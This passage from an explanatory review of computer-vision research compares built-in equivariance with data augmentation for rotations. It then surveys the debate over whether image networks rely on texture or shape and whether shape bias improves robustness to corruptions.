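A more likely explanation is that some networks learn new features during training, which changes which images they treat as similar. They can then treat two views of an airplane as similar even if the pixels are not, which fits Cooper and colleagues' idea that invariance spreads through features the objects share. Perin and Deny acknowledge that their theory does not cover networks whose features change substantially, and that such networks might learn symmetries. The experiments also differed in the number of fully seen classes, the spacing of angles and the kind of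 images, and none varied all three together.

A kernel method that updates its measure of similarity can learn a symmetry. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) tested one on addition modulo 61, where sums start again from 0 at 61. Swapping the two numbers leaves the answer the same, as does adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other. After each round of fitting, the method gave more weight to the parts of the input that most affected its predictions. Trained on a random half of all pairs of numbers, it answered every remaining pair correctly, and its learned measure of similarity reflected these symmetries.

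More complete training data did not always help. When Tomàs and colleagues trained the method on every pair except those of two equal numbers, such as 7 + 7, it got all the missing pairs wrong. With a Gaussian kernel, removing one more randomly chosen pair from training raised accuracy on the held-out pairs to 98%. The original training set contained both orders of every pair, and removing one pair broke that symmetry. Image classifiers may not behave the same way, but the result shows that learning a symmetry can depend on which examples are missing as well as how many.

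### Augmenting every class

When a program can produce a transformation, a developer can apply it to training images from every class, so the invariance does not need to spread between classes. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that this can work as well as building the invariance into the network. Their proof covers networks without nonlinear steps, trained with squared error on images that together span all possible inputs. If training includes every transformation in a finite cyclic group, such as the four quarter turns, the best solution is the same one that a network with built-in invariance would reach, and training has no other minimum to get stuck in. A linear network that is invariant on enough different images is invariant on all images, so it cannot have the partial invariance that Azulay and Weiss describe.

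Nonlinear networks have weaker guarantees. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that full augmentation can produce exact equivariance on average over random starting weights, while a single network learns it only approximately. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) bounds how far the average of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks can depart from equivariance when they train on only some of the transformations in a group. The bound depends on the largest distance from any transformation in the group to the nearest one in training. For rotations, that distance is 45 degrees after training on quarter turns and 22.5 degrees after training on eight evenly spaced angles.

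Some designs can learn an invariance that extends well beyond the training range. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify objects from point clouds, which are lists of 3D coordinates. The invariance the transformers learned from small rotations, shifts or changes of size carried over to larger ones. For rotations, they were nearly as accurate as PointNet, a network with modules that can learn to bring objects into a standard orientation.

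The researchers attribute the result for rotation to how a transformer compares points. Its comparison score for points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, which stay the same when the whole object is rotated. A transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object compared points in almost the same way at every rotation angle. Transformations that change angles, such as shearing, were much harder to learn, even from many altered copies.

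These transformers saw augmented examples of every class, so the experiment tested whether they generalized to new ranges of a transformation, not to new classes. The mechanism also depends on the input being a list of coordinates. A vision transformer for photographs instead compares patches of pixels, and rotating a photograph rearranges the pixels within each patch.

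## Building the symmetry into the network

Perin and Deny concluded that conventional networks cannot learn a symmetry that their design lacks. A developer who knows the symmetry can build it into the design instead. Convolution already does this for shifts, and networks without downsampling keep that property through to the output. Li and Cheng credit Cohen and Welling (2016) with extending the idea to rotations and reflections with the group-equivariant convolution.

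### One filter in four orientations

To handle quarter turns, a group-equivariant layer learns one filter, F₀, and makes three more by rotating it anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It then slides all four across the image.

A picture of the letter L on a 3-by-3 grid has rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a filter F₀ has rows (1, −1) and (2, 1). Rotating F₀ counterclockwise by successive quarter turns gives F₁ with rows (−1, 1) and (1, 2), F₂ with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and F₃ with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). A filter's response at each position is the sum of the products of each weight and the pixel beneath it. At the corner of the L, F₀ gives 1×1 − 1×0 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 4. The table shows each filter's largest response anywhere in the picture.

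| Picture | F₀ | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | Largest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright L | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After a quarter turn | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| After a half turn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| After three quarter turns | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each quarter turn of the picture moves every number one column to the right, and the last number returns to the first column. This happens because turning both the picture and the filter only turns the map of responses. If R is a quarter turn and ⋆ stands for sliding a filter across a picture, then

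(Rx) ⋆ F₍ₖ₊₁₎ = R(x ⋆ Fₖ).

The features are therefore equivariant, and taking the largest of the four makes the result invariant. An ordinary convolution with only F₀ would give 4, 3, 1 and 2 for the four pictures, and later layers would have to learn from examples that all four values belong to the same letter.

Any other filter weights would produce the same pattern. A network built this way therefore gives the same answer when a picture is rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, even if it was trained only on upright pictures. If it mislabels the upright picture, it makes the same mistake on all three rotations.

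A later layer receives four maps, one for each orientation, so its filter has four slices. To rotate the filter, the layer rotates each slice and moves it one place along in the cycle of orientations. Designers usually pool over orientations only at the end. If the first layer pooled its four responses, later layers could detect two strokes but could not tell whether they were parallel or at right angles.

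### Angles between the built-in ones

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square grid exactly onto another pixel. A 45-degree turn moves a pixel at (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), which lies between pixels, so a program has to round or interpolate.

*EquiVLA* (2026) calculates the effect of this rounding for a robot-control model that converts camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model runs a vision transformer on rotated copies of the image, moves each patch's features back to the nearest place on the original grid, and averages the features across copies. The calculation uses eight built-in angles and a 14-by-14 grid of patches. For the worst pair of rotations, rounding after each one puts 35% of the patches in a different place from rounding once after both.

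Building in more angles narrows the gaps between them but takes more computation. On simulated tasks, the original model, which had no built-in rotation, succeeded 78.1% of the time and took 64 milliseconds per step. With four angles built in, the success rate rose to 91.6% and the time per step to 161 milliseconds. Eight angles raised these figures to 92.6% and 194 milliseconds, and sixteen raised them to 94.3% and 243 milliseconds.

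The original model's weights also do not fit an equivariant design. EquiVLA could keep the pretrained vision and language parts unchanged, but had to train the part that outputs movements from scratch.

### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation handles the symmetry before the network sees the picture. A program estimates the picture's angle θ(x), turns the picture back by that angle, and passes it to an ordinary network h:

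f(x) = h(R(−θ(x))x).

Here R(α) is a turn by any angle α. If the picture turns by α and the estimate rises by α too, the two cancel:

f(R(α)x) = h(R(−θ(x) − α)R(α)x) = h(R(−θ(x))x) = f(x).

The network h needs no special design. Shifman and Weiss's crop selection works in the same way for shifts.

A reliable θ is hard to find. One common method lines up the direction in which the object is most spread out with a fixed axis. For a pencil, this direction doesn't show which end is the point, so the program needs another rule to choose between two poses half a turn apart. A plate has no longest direction, so a little pixel noise could determine its angle. Near such cases, a tiny change in the picture can cause a large turn in the network's input.

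Wang tested this method on 3D point clouds. For most shapes it was as exact as a built-in symmetry, with an error of about 3 parts in 10 million and no measurable extra computation. The error grew as a shape's spread in two directions became nearly equal, but was only 5 parts in 100,000 in the closest case tested. The test coordinates had no noise, and Wang expects estimates made from camera images to add some.

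A network can also learn to canonicalise. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) does this for objects that change size independently of each other and of the background. Its method made segmentation networks more consistent than augmentation did, even when the loss included a term rewarding consistency.

### Training on a quarter of the circle

Wang compared an equivariant network with an ordinary one on an artificial prediction task. Each network had to predict the next state of a system from an action and the current state, which was described by a set of two-dimensional vectors. The correct answers came from a fixed random network whose output rotated with its input. The equivariant model had about 3,500 weights, and the ordinary network had 5.7 times as many.

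Both trained only on inputs oriented between 0 and 90 degrees. In the table, a model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

| Orientation of the test inputs | Equivariant model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° (used in training) | 0.0014 | 0.032 |
| 90° to 180° | 0.0015 | 0.68 |
| 180° to 270° | 0.0014 | 3.41 |
| 270° to 360° | 0.0017 | 1.24 |

From the trained quarter to the worst one, the equivariant model's error grew 1.17-fold and the ordinary network's 107-fold. The equivariant result follows from the design. If F(x) is the prediction and y the correct answer, then

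‖F(Rx) − Ry‖ = ‖R(F(x) − y)‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖,

because a rotation does not change lengths. The same inputs, once rotated, must give exactly the same error whatever the weights are. The extra 17% probably comes from using different random inputs in each quarter. As Wang points out, a flat error mainly confirms that the code is correct, so the informative part of the experiment is how badly the ordinary network failed.

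The 107-fold figure comes from a single pair of trained models, and the ordinary network was trained without rotated examples. The task also suited the equivariant model, because a network of the same family had generated the answers. This may be why its error was more than 20 times lower even at the trained orientations. When Wang took the input states from a simulated robot task, the ordinary network's error grew only 7-fold. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, the two models did about equally well at the original orientations. After random 3D rotations of the recordings, the ordinary network's error was 11 times as large, while the equivariant model's error was unchanged.

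An equivariant model's error can be the same at every orientation and still be large. In an experiment on 3D point clouds with 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 at every orientation. The ordinary network's error was 0.22 at the orientations it was trained on and 3.15 at the others.

Training on rotated examples removed most of the ordinary network's disadvantage. In a separate two-dimensional run, augmentation over the full circle cut the growth in its error from 67-fold to 1.06-fold. In three dimensions, augmentation over all rotations cut it from 951-fold to 1.46-fold. Augmentation over only half the circle did not remove most of the disadvantage. In that case, a larger network and 16 times as much data raised the growth from 30-fold to 49-fold, because the error fell faster at the covered angles than at the others.

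### Where no symmetry is available

A developer has to know the symmetry in advance, and the data must have it. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) deliberately built the wrong symmetry into a network. The networks classified points on a flat ring where two classes alternate like petals, so the pattern repeats after a fixed angle. One network averaged its output over the correct turns, and another over the same number of turns at 0.7 times the correct angle. The second needed more training examples to reach 80% accuracy than a network with no built-in symmetry, and its disadvantage tended to grow with the number of petals. Adly describes the study as exploratory but considers this its most reliable result.

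Building a symmetry into a network can help even when the symmetry is only approximate. Wang broke the rotational symmetry of a 3D system by adding an effect along one fixed direction. The equivariant model could not represent this effect, and its error over all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84 when the effect was strongest. An ordinary network trained on a limited range of orientations still did slightly worse, with an error of 0.94.

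Photographs cause a further problem, because turning a scene is not always the same as turning its picture. *EquiVLA* tested this in simulation by turning the objects and the robot's gripper by up to 25 degrees in either direction while keeping the cameras still. With no turn, the EquiVLA model succeeded 98.0% of the time and the original model 83.4%. After a 10-degree turn in one direction, these rates fell to 54.4% and 25.0%. Beyond 15 degrees, every version did badly, including one with rotation built into only the part that outputs movements.

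The paper attributes this to the demonstrations, which varied little in orientation, and to the camera, which looked down at a slant, so the perspective changed as the scene turned. The eight built-in angles were also 45 degrees apart, and zero was the only test angle among them. EquiVLA still averaged 43.7% over all eleven test angles, against 33.0% for the original model.

Rotating an object in depth brings hidden sides into view, so it is not a symmetry of a flat picture. Wang's models could handle every 3D rotation because their input was a list of 3D coordinates, which included the far side of the object.

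Most distortions cannot be built in like this because they destroy information, so they have no inverse and cannot form a group. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbours can turn a fine checkerboard and a flat grey patch into the same grey. Noise that pushes pixels past black or white also loses information. Exact invariance to blur would also be undesirable, because the network would have to give the same label to any two pictures that look the same after blurring, even if they were easy to tell apart when sharp.

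### Whether augmentation catches up

With enough data and computation, a network might learn a symmetry well enough that building it in no longer helps. Most recent tests of this come from physics and chemistry, where rotational symmetry is often exact.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. One was equivariant to 3D rotations, reflections and shifts, and the other was a standard design. They varied the amount of training computation C by a factor of 1,000 and fitted the lowest achievable error L for each:

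L_standard = 1.03 / C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The equivariant model had about half the error at every budget. The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the experiment does not clearly show that the gap was changing.

Augmentation helped only when data were scarce. With a small training set repeated for thousands of epochs, it made the standard transformer as accurate as the equivariant one. When there was so much data that training used each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model remained more accurate. But Brehmer and colleagues counted computation in idealised operations, and models with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time. Engineers have put more work into standard transformers, so they may be the better choice for a fixed amount of time or money. The largest training run also used only about a millionth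 of the computation used for the biggest language models of 2024.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger advantage for built-in symmetry in models of the forces between atoms. The error of equivariant models fell faster as computation increased, so their lead widened. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared built-in symmetry with augmentation in the same network, trained to predict molecular properties. The network improved more with additional data when symmetry was built in, but augmentation sometimes did better when there was very little data.

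EquiVLA's lead over the original model also grew with the number of demonstrations, from 1.8 points with a tenth of them to 14.5 points with all of them. This contradicts the paper's description of equivariance as most useful when demonstrations are limited.

However, Brehmer and colleagues cite two models whose developers found no benefit from equivariant designs and used augmentation instead. One is AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, and the other generates the 3D shapes of molecules.

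Adly reports that augmentation matched built-in symmetry exactly when the network also averaged its outputs over all the rotations at test time. Without that averaging, the augmented network failed to reach 80% accuracy where the equivariant model succeeded. The exact match was to be expected. The augmented network had already averaged its outputs over the same rotations during training, before computing the loss, so averaging them at test time made it perform the same calculation as the equivariant model. Ordinary augmentation averages the losses instead, so this result does not show that it would do as well.

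There is less evidence from images, and it is mixed. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a 2020 comparison by Quiroga and colleagues that found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification. It also cites work by Gerken and colleagues (2022) on segmenting spherical images, where equivariant networks did much better than networks trained with data augmentation. The augmented networks improved with larger models and datasets but did not catch up.

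Augmentation can also make a network's features more equivariant, though not exactly equivariant. In *SEIS* (2026), training a network that segments photographs with rotations, shifts and other geometric changes raised the equivariance score of one layer from about 0.44 to 0.63.

Li and Cheng tried a compromise on ImageNet. They gave a standard network several rotated views of each picture, which it aligned and combined internally. On rotations beyond the training range, their ordinary network had lost about 18 points of accuracy, and this method raised accuracy by 1.34 points. Their measure of equivariance error, which is zero for an exactly equivariant network, fell only from 0.98 to 0.83.

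## Texture and shape: which cues networks use, and whether changing them helps

Developers can build tolerance of rotation into a network, but not tolerance of noise or blur, because these destroy information. Another proposal for dealing with such distortions is to change which cues a network relies on. Noise, snow or pixelation can quickly spoil an object's texture, such as the wrinkles on an elephant's skin, while leaving its shape clear. A network that recognises elephants by their skin should therefore fail on distorted pictures sooner than one that recognises them by their outline.

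An earlier finding by Brendel and Bethge made this idea plausible. They built BagNets, networks that examine small windows of a picture separately and never relate distant ones. A BagNet with 9-by-9-pixel windows put the correct ImageNet class among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, so much of the task requires no knowledge of whole shapes.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 broad classes, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each class. For animals, they used patches of skin or fur as textures, and for objects such as bottles, they used pictures crowded with those objects. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study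 classified correctly.

The researchers combined object photographs with texture pictures using style transfer. This method adjusts an image's pixels to make a separate network's features match those of the photograph at each position, and to make the features' statistics across all positions match those of the texture picture. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made five images for every pairing of shape class and texture class, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis those in which the two classes were the same.

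The measure is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50 had 22.1%, VGG-16 had 17.2% and AlexNet had 42.9%. Even volunteers whom the researchers told to ignore the shape and report the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50. Its answer matched the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. On the remaining images, about 40% of the total, its answer matched neither.

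### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues created another handcrafted augmentation, Stylized-ImageNet, to teach a network to use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The painting's brush strokes and colours replace the original surface, so texture no longer indicates the class, but most outlines survive. They used a different style-transfer method for the test images, so the network could not do well just by getting used to one method.

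Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows top-five accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | Ordinary photographs | Stylised photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50, stylised | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel windows, ordinary | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel windows, stylised | 10.9 | 10.0 |

The BagNet could hardly learn to classify the stylised images, which confirms that repainting removes most of the information in small patches. ResNet-50 could learn to classify them, and training on them transferred to ordinary photographs much better than training on ordinary photographs transferred to stylised images.

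The stylised networks in that comparison started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs, so some of ResNet-50's 82.6% might come from that earlier training. However, the BagNet also started from such weights and still fell from 70.0% to 10.9%, so stylised training can erase most of what a network learned before.

The stylised ResNet-50 also did better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion tested, including uniform noise and low contrast, although it had trained on none of them. This was striking because some of the same researchers had previously found almost no transfer between two kinds of noise. The exception was blur, which harmed the stylised network more. The researchers suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

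Results on ImageNet-C were more mixed. The table lists accuracy for clean images. Its other numbers are errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better for those.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 56.6 |
| Stylised only | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 63.6 | 79.0 |
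| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 67.6 | 55.7 |

The network trained only on stylised images, which had a shape bias of 81%, had a slightly higher overall error on distorted images than the ordinary network. But its accuracy on clean images was already 16 points lower, so it lost less accuracy to the distortions. Training on both stylised and ordinary photographs gave a clear improvement, lowering the error on 13 of the 15 distortions. In object detection too, stylised training alone left the score at about 70.6, while training on both raised it to 74.0.

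Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a shape-based representation makes networks robust. But training on stylised images both raised the network's shape bias and gave it far more varied images, and either change could have produced the improvement in robustness. Mintun and colleagues later found that most of the improvement disappeared on distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C, which suggests that it is less general than it first seemed.

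### Whether the test measures reliance on texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict experiments favour texture for networks and shape for people. Style transfer copies colours and small contours along with the texture, so the "texture" cue is a mixture. It also spreads that cue over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the picture. The volunteers answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

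There is good evidence that background texture in the test images lowers networks' measured shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially, and ordinary networks gained about as much from this change to the test as they would have from stylised training. Geirhos and colleagues had run a similar check, filling silhouettes with textures, and had also found a weaker texture bias. They considered those results harder to interpret because the images did not separate shape from texture cleanly.

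Burgert and colleagues also object that a preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much a network needs either of them. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from the 16 classes. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the contour of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty volunteers saw the same pictures and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that the volunteers and each network kept.

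| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |

Breaking up small contours reduced ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing surfaces did. A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy the network kept when local shape was removed, so this weakness does not come from its architecture alone.

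However, the two manipulations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that their smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Losing four-fifths of one cue should hurt performance more than losing half of another. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. Their results are good evidence that ResNet-50 can work with much less surface detail, but weaker evidence that it relies more on local shape than on texture.

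Part of the disagreement is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of one bottle's neck as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with networks recognising objects largely from small pieces. The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. ResNet-50 relied more on texture when Burgert and colleagues trained it on aerial and satellite pictures, and more on colour when they trained it on medical images.

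### Whether people can see the textures

A test of whether a network prefers shape or texture works only if both cues are recognisable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in the original cue-conflict images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

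People may therefore have favored shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures. That would also explain why Geirhos and colleagues' volunteers had such trouble reporting texture when they tried to. It does not explain why the networks' answers matched the texture far more often than the shape.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias formula. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right. Shape bias can therefore rise because a network gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes. Restricting the answers to a few classes causes another problem. A network that ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second gets credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not a permitted answer.

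Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue separately on 6,000 images. Ten classes, such as clocks, have distinctive shapes, and ten others, such as strawberries, have distinctive textures. Human agreement was 0.98 for the new shape images and 0.80 for the new texture images. For each cue, the score is

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking for image i. A network that ranks the correct class second on one image and fourth on another scores (1/2 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.375.

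A network's relative preference for texture is its texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For an ordinary ResNet-50, this was 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new test also changed which kinds of training seemed to promote shape. Adversarial training appeared to raise shape preference strongly on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on the new ones.

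Kim and colleagues justify their benchmark partly by showing that it gives the results they expected from each training method, which is not independent evidence that it is right. Their shape and texture images also show different classes, so a score of 0.49 means that the network is about equally good at the two sets. The network could still rely more on texture when both cues are present in one object.

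### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues measured how much networks use whole-object shape without setting it against texture. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. To do this, they used a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the researchers had the model work towards the wolf in one arrangement and the elephant in the other, then put the pieces back in their original order and combined the two results.

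Since both pictures contain identical pieces, a network that only checks which pieces are present cannot tell them apart. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ [both pictures in pair i correct],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. There were 72 pairs and nine possible animals, so blind guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

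ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs (16.7%). A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 23.6%, and some transformers with other kinds of training came close to human performance. Three BagNets, which are restricted to small windows, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. A network could in principle have used the small patterns where neighbouring pieces meet, but the BagNets evidently could not solve the puzzles that way.

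Stylised training and adversarial training both greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A network can therefore learn to disregard texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together. This weakens Geirhos and colleagues' explanation of their result, since the network they described as shape-based may have been using other local cues. Doshi and colleagues found that the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images still depended mainly on small fragments.

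Across the 86 networks, the configural score correlated at 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. This suggests recognising whole shapes might help with distortions after all. But the networks differed in size, design and training data, and any of these could have raised both the configural score and robustness to noise. The puzzle pictures, which were computer-generated paintings of animals, may also suit some networks better than others.

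### How augmentation changes the preference

Convolutional networks can learn shape when a task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The preference for texture must therefore come mostly from training on ImageNet, and the researchers traced part of it to data augmentation.

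Random crops were one cause of the networks' reliance on texture. A crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface, so texture becomes the more dependable clue. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with a fixed central crop. Shape bias also rose in the other three designs tested. However, removing random crops lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

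Changes to an image's appearance had the opposite effect. Distorting the colours in half the training images raised shape bias to 25.8%, blurring raised it to 25.2%, and adding noise raised it to 30.7%. Quarter-turn rotations left it at 19.4%. The researchers then added the helpful changes one after another, so each row in the table includes the changes above it. The last three columns show accuracy in percent.

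| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet | Sketches | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| + changes to 75% of images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

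Simple distortions and gentler crops were enough to make a network choose shape more often than texture, without repainting the images. Accuracy on sketches, which have outlines but almost no texture, rose by 5.7 points with colour distortion alone. After that, shape bias more than doubled, but accuracy on sketches rose by only another 2.4 points. If shape bias were what helped with sketches, the later rows should show larger gains.

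Ordinary networks also encode more information about shape than their outputs reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the shape class of cue-conflict images from the features of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture, where chance was 6.25%. AlexNet and ResNet-50 lost some of this shape information in the last stages before the output.

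### Raising shape bias without raising robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, used edge maps to raise shape bias without also raising the variety of the training images. Edge maps are black-and-white drawings of an image's contours. They contain shape but almost no texture, and they have none of the variety of painted styles.

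The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained every network except the ordinary one first on its own kind of image, then on a combination that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, the shape bias calculated from those counts, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 distortions.

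| First training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, with stylised photographs added later | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

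Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias, but accuracy on distorted images fell by nearly three points. The most robust network was trained on blends of photographs and stylised edge maps, and it gave fewer shape answers than any other network except the ordinary one.

Mummadi and colleagues compared the networks by counting their shape answers, and by that count the edge-map network was more shape-based than the stylised one. The usual formula reverses the order because the stylised network gave almost no texture answers. The main result holds on either measure, since the edge-map network was much more shape-based than the ordinary one but no more robust. The researchers found similar patterns with three other network designs and in a comparison on 200 classes, where adding edge maps to stylised training raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, while accuracy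 on distorted images fell from 52.4% to 47.7%.

They conclude that stylised training works as strong augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. On this view, useful training images vary widely in appearance but still resemble photographs. Edge maps do not resemble photographs, which may be why they did not help. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as taking them from paintings.

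In a further experiment, Mummadi and colleagues froze the filters of an ordinary network and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its features. When they did this on blurred training images, accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Using stylised images instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had apparently already learned features that work for blurred or stylised images but gave them too little weight. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that shape information is present in ordinary networks and partly lost before the output. The method is not a remedy for unknown distortions, because the adjustment used the test distortion itself.

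Comparisons across many networks also fail to show a general benefit from shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among their 48 ResNet-50 networks, those with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite across 16 designs trained in the same way. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, the relationship between shape bias and other kinds of generalisation was often different for adversarially trained networks than for the rest. Whether shape bias seems useful thus depends on what else differs between the networks. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained with different augmentations and reports that a higher shape bias usually went with better robustness to changes of style but worse robustness to noise.

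### Training modelled on the development of human sight

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) makes the best recent case for connecting shape with robustness. Newborns see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their sight improves over years. The researchers combined published measurements of this development, from birth to age 25, into a training schedule. In one version, each pass through the training set represents two months of life.

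The program alters each image in three ways that become weaker as training proceeds. It blurs the image to match the sharpness of vision at that age, and it mixes the colour picture with a grey copy. To imitate poor sensitivity to contrast, it splits the image into wave patterns of different frequencies and deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

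P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the age in months, and C is the measured contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. β and λ are settings the researchers chose. Suppose P_max is 1,000,000, β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. At the start, when C is 0, the threshold is 100, and the program deletes every pattern weaker than that. If C has reached 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 5. The strong patterns that survive early on mostly carry the overall structure of objects, while many of the weak ones carry texture.

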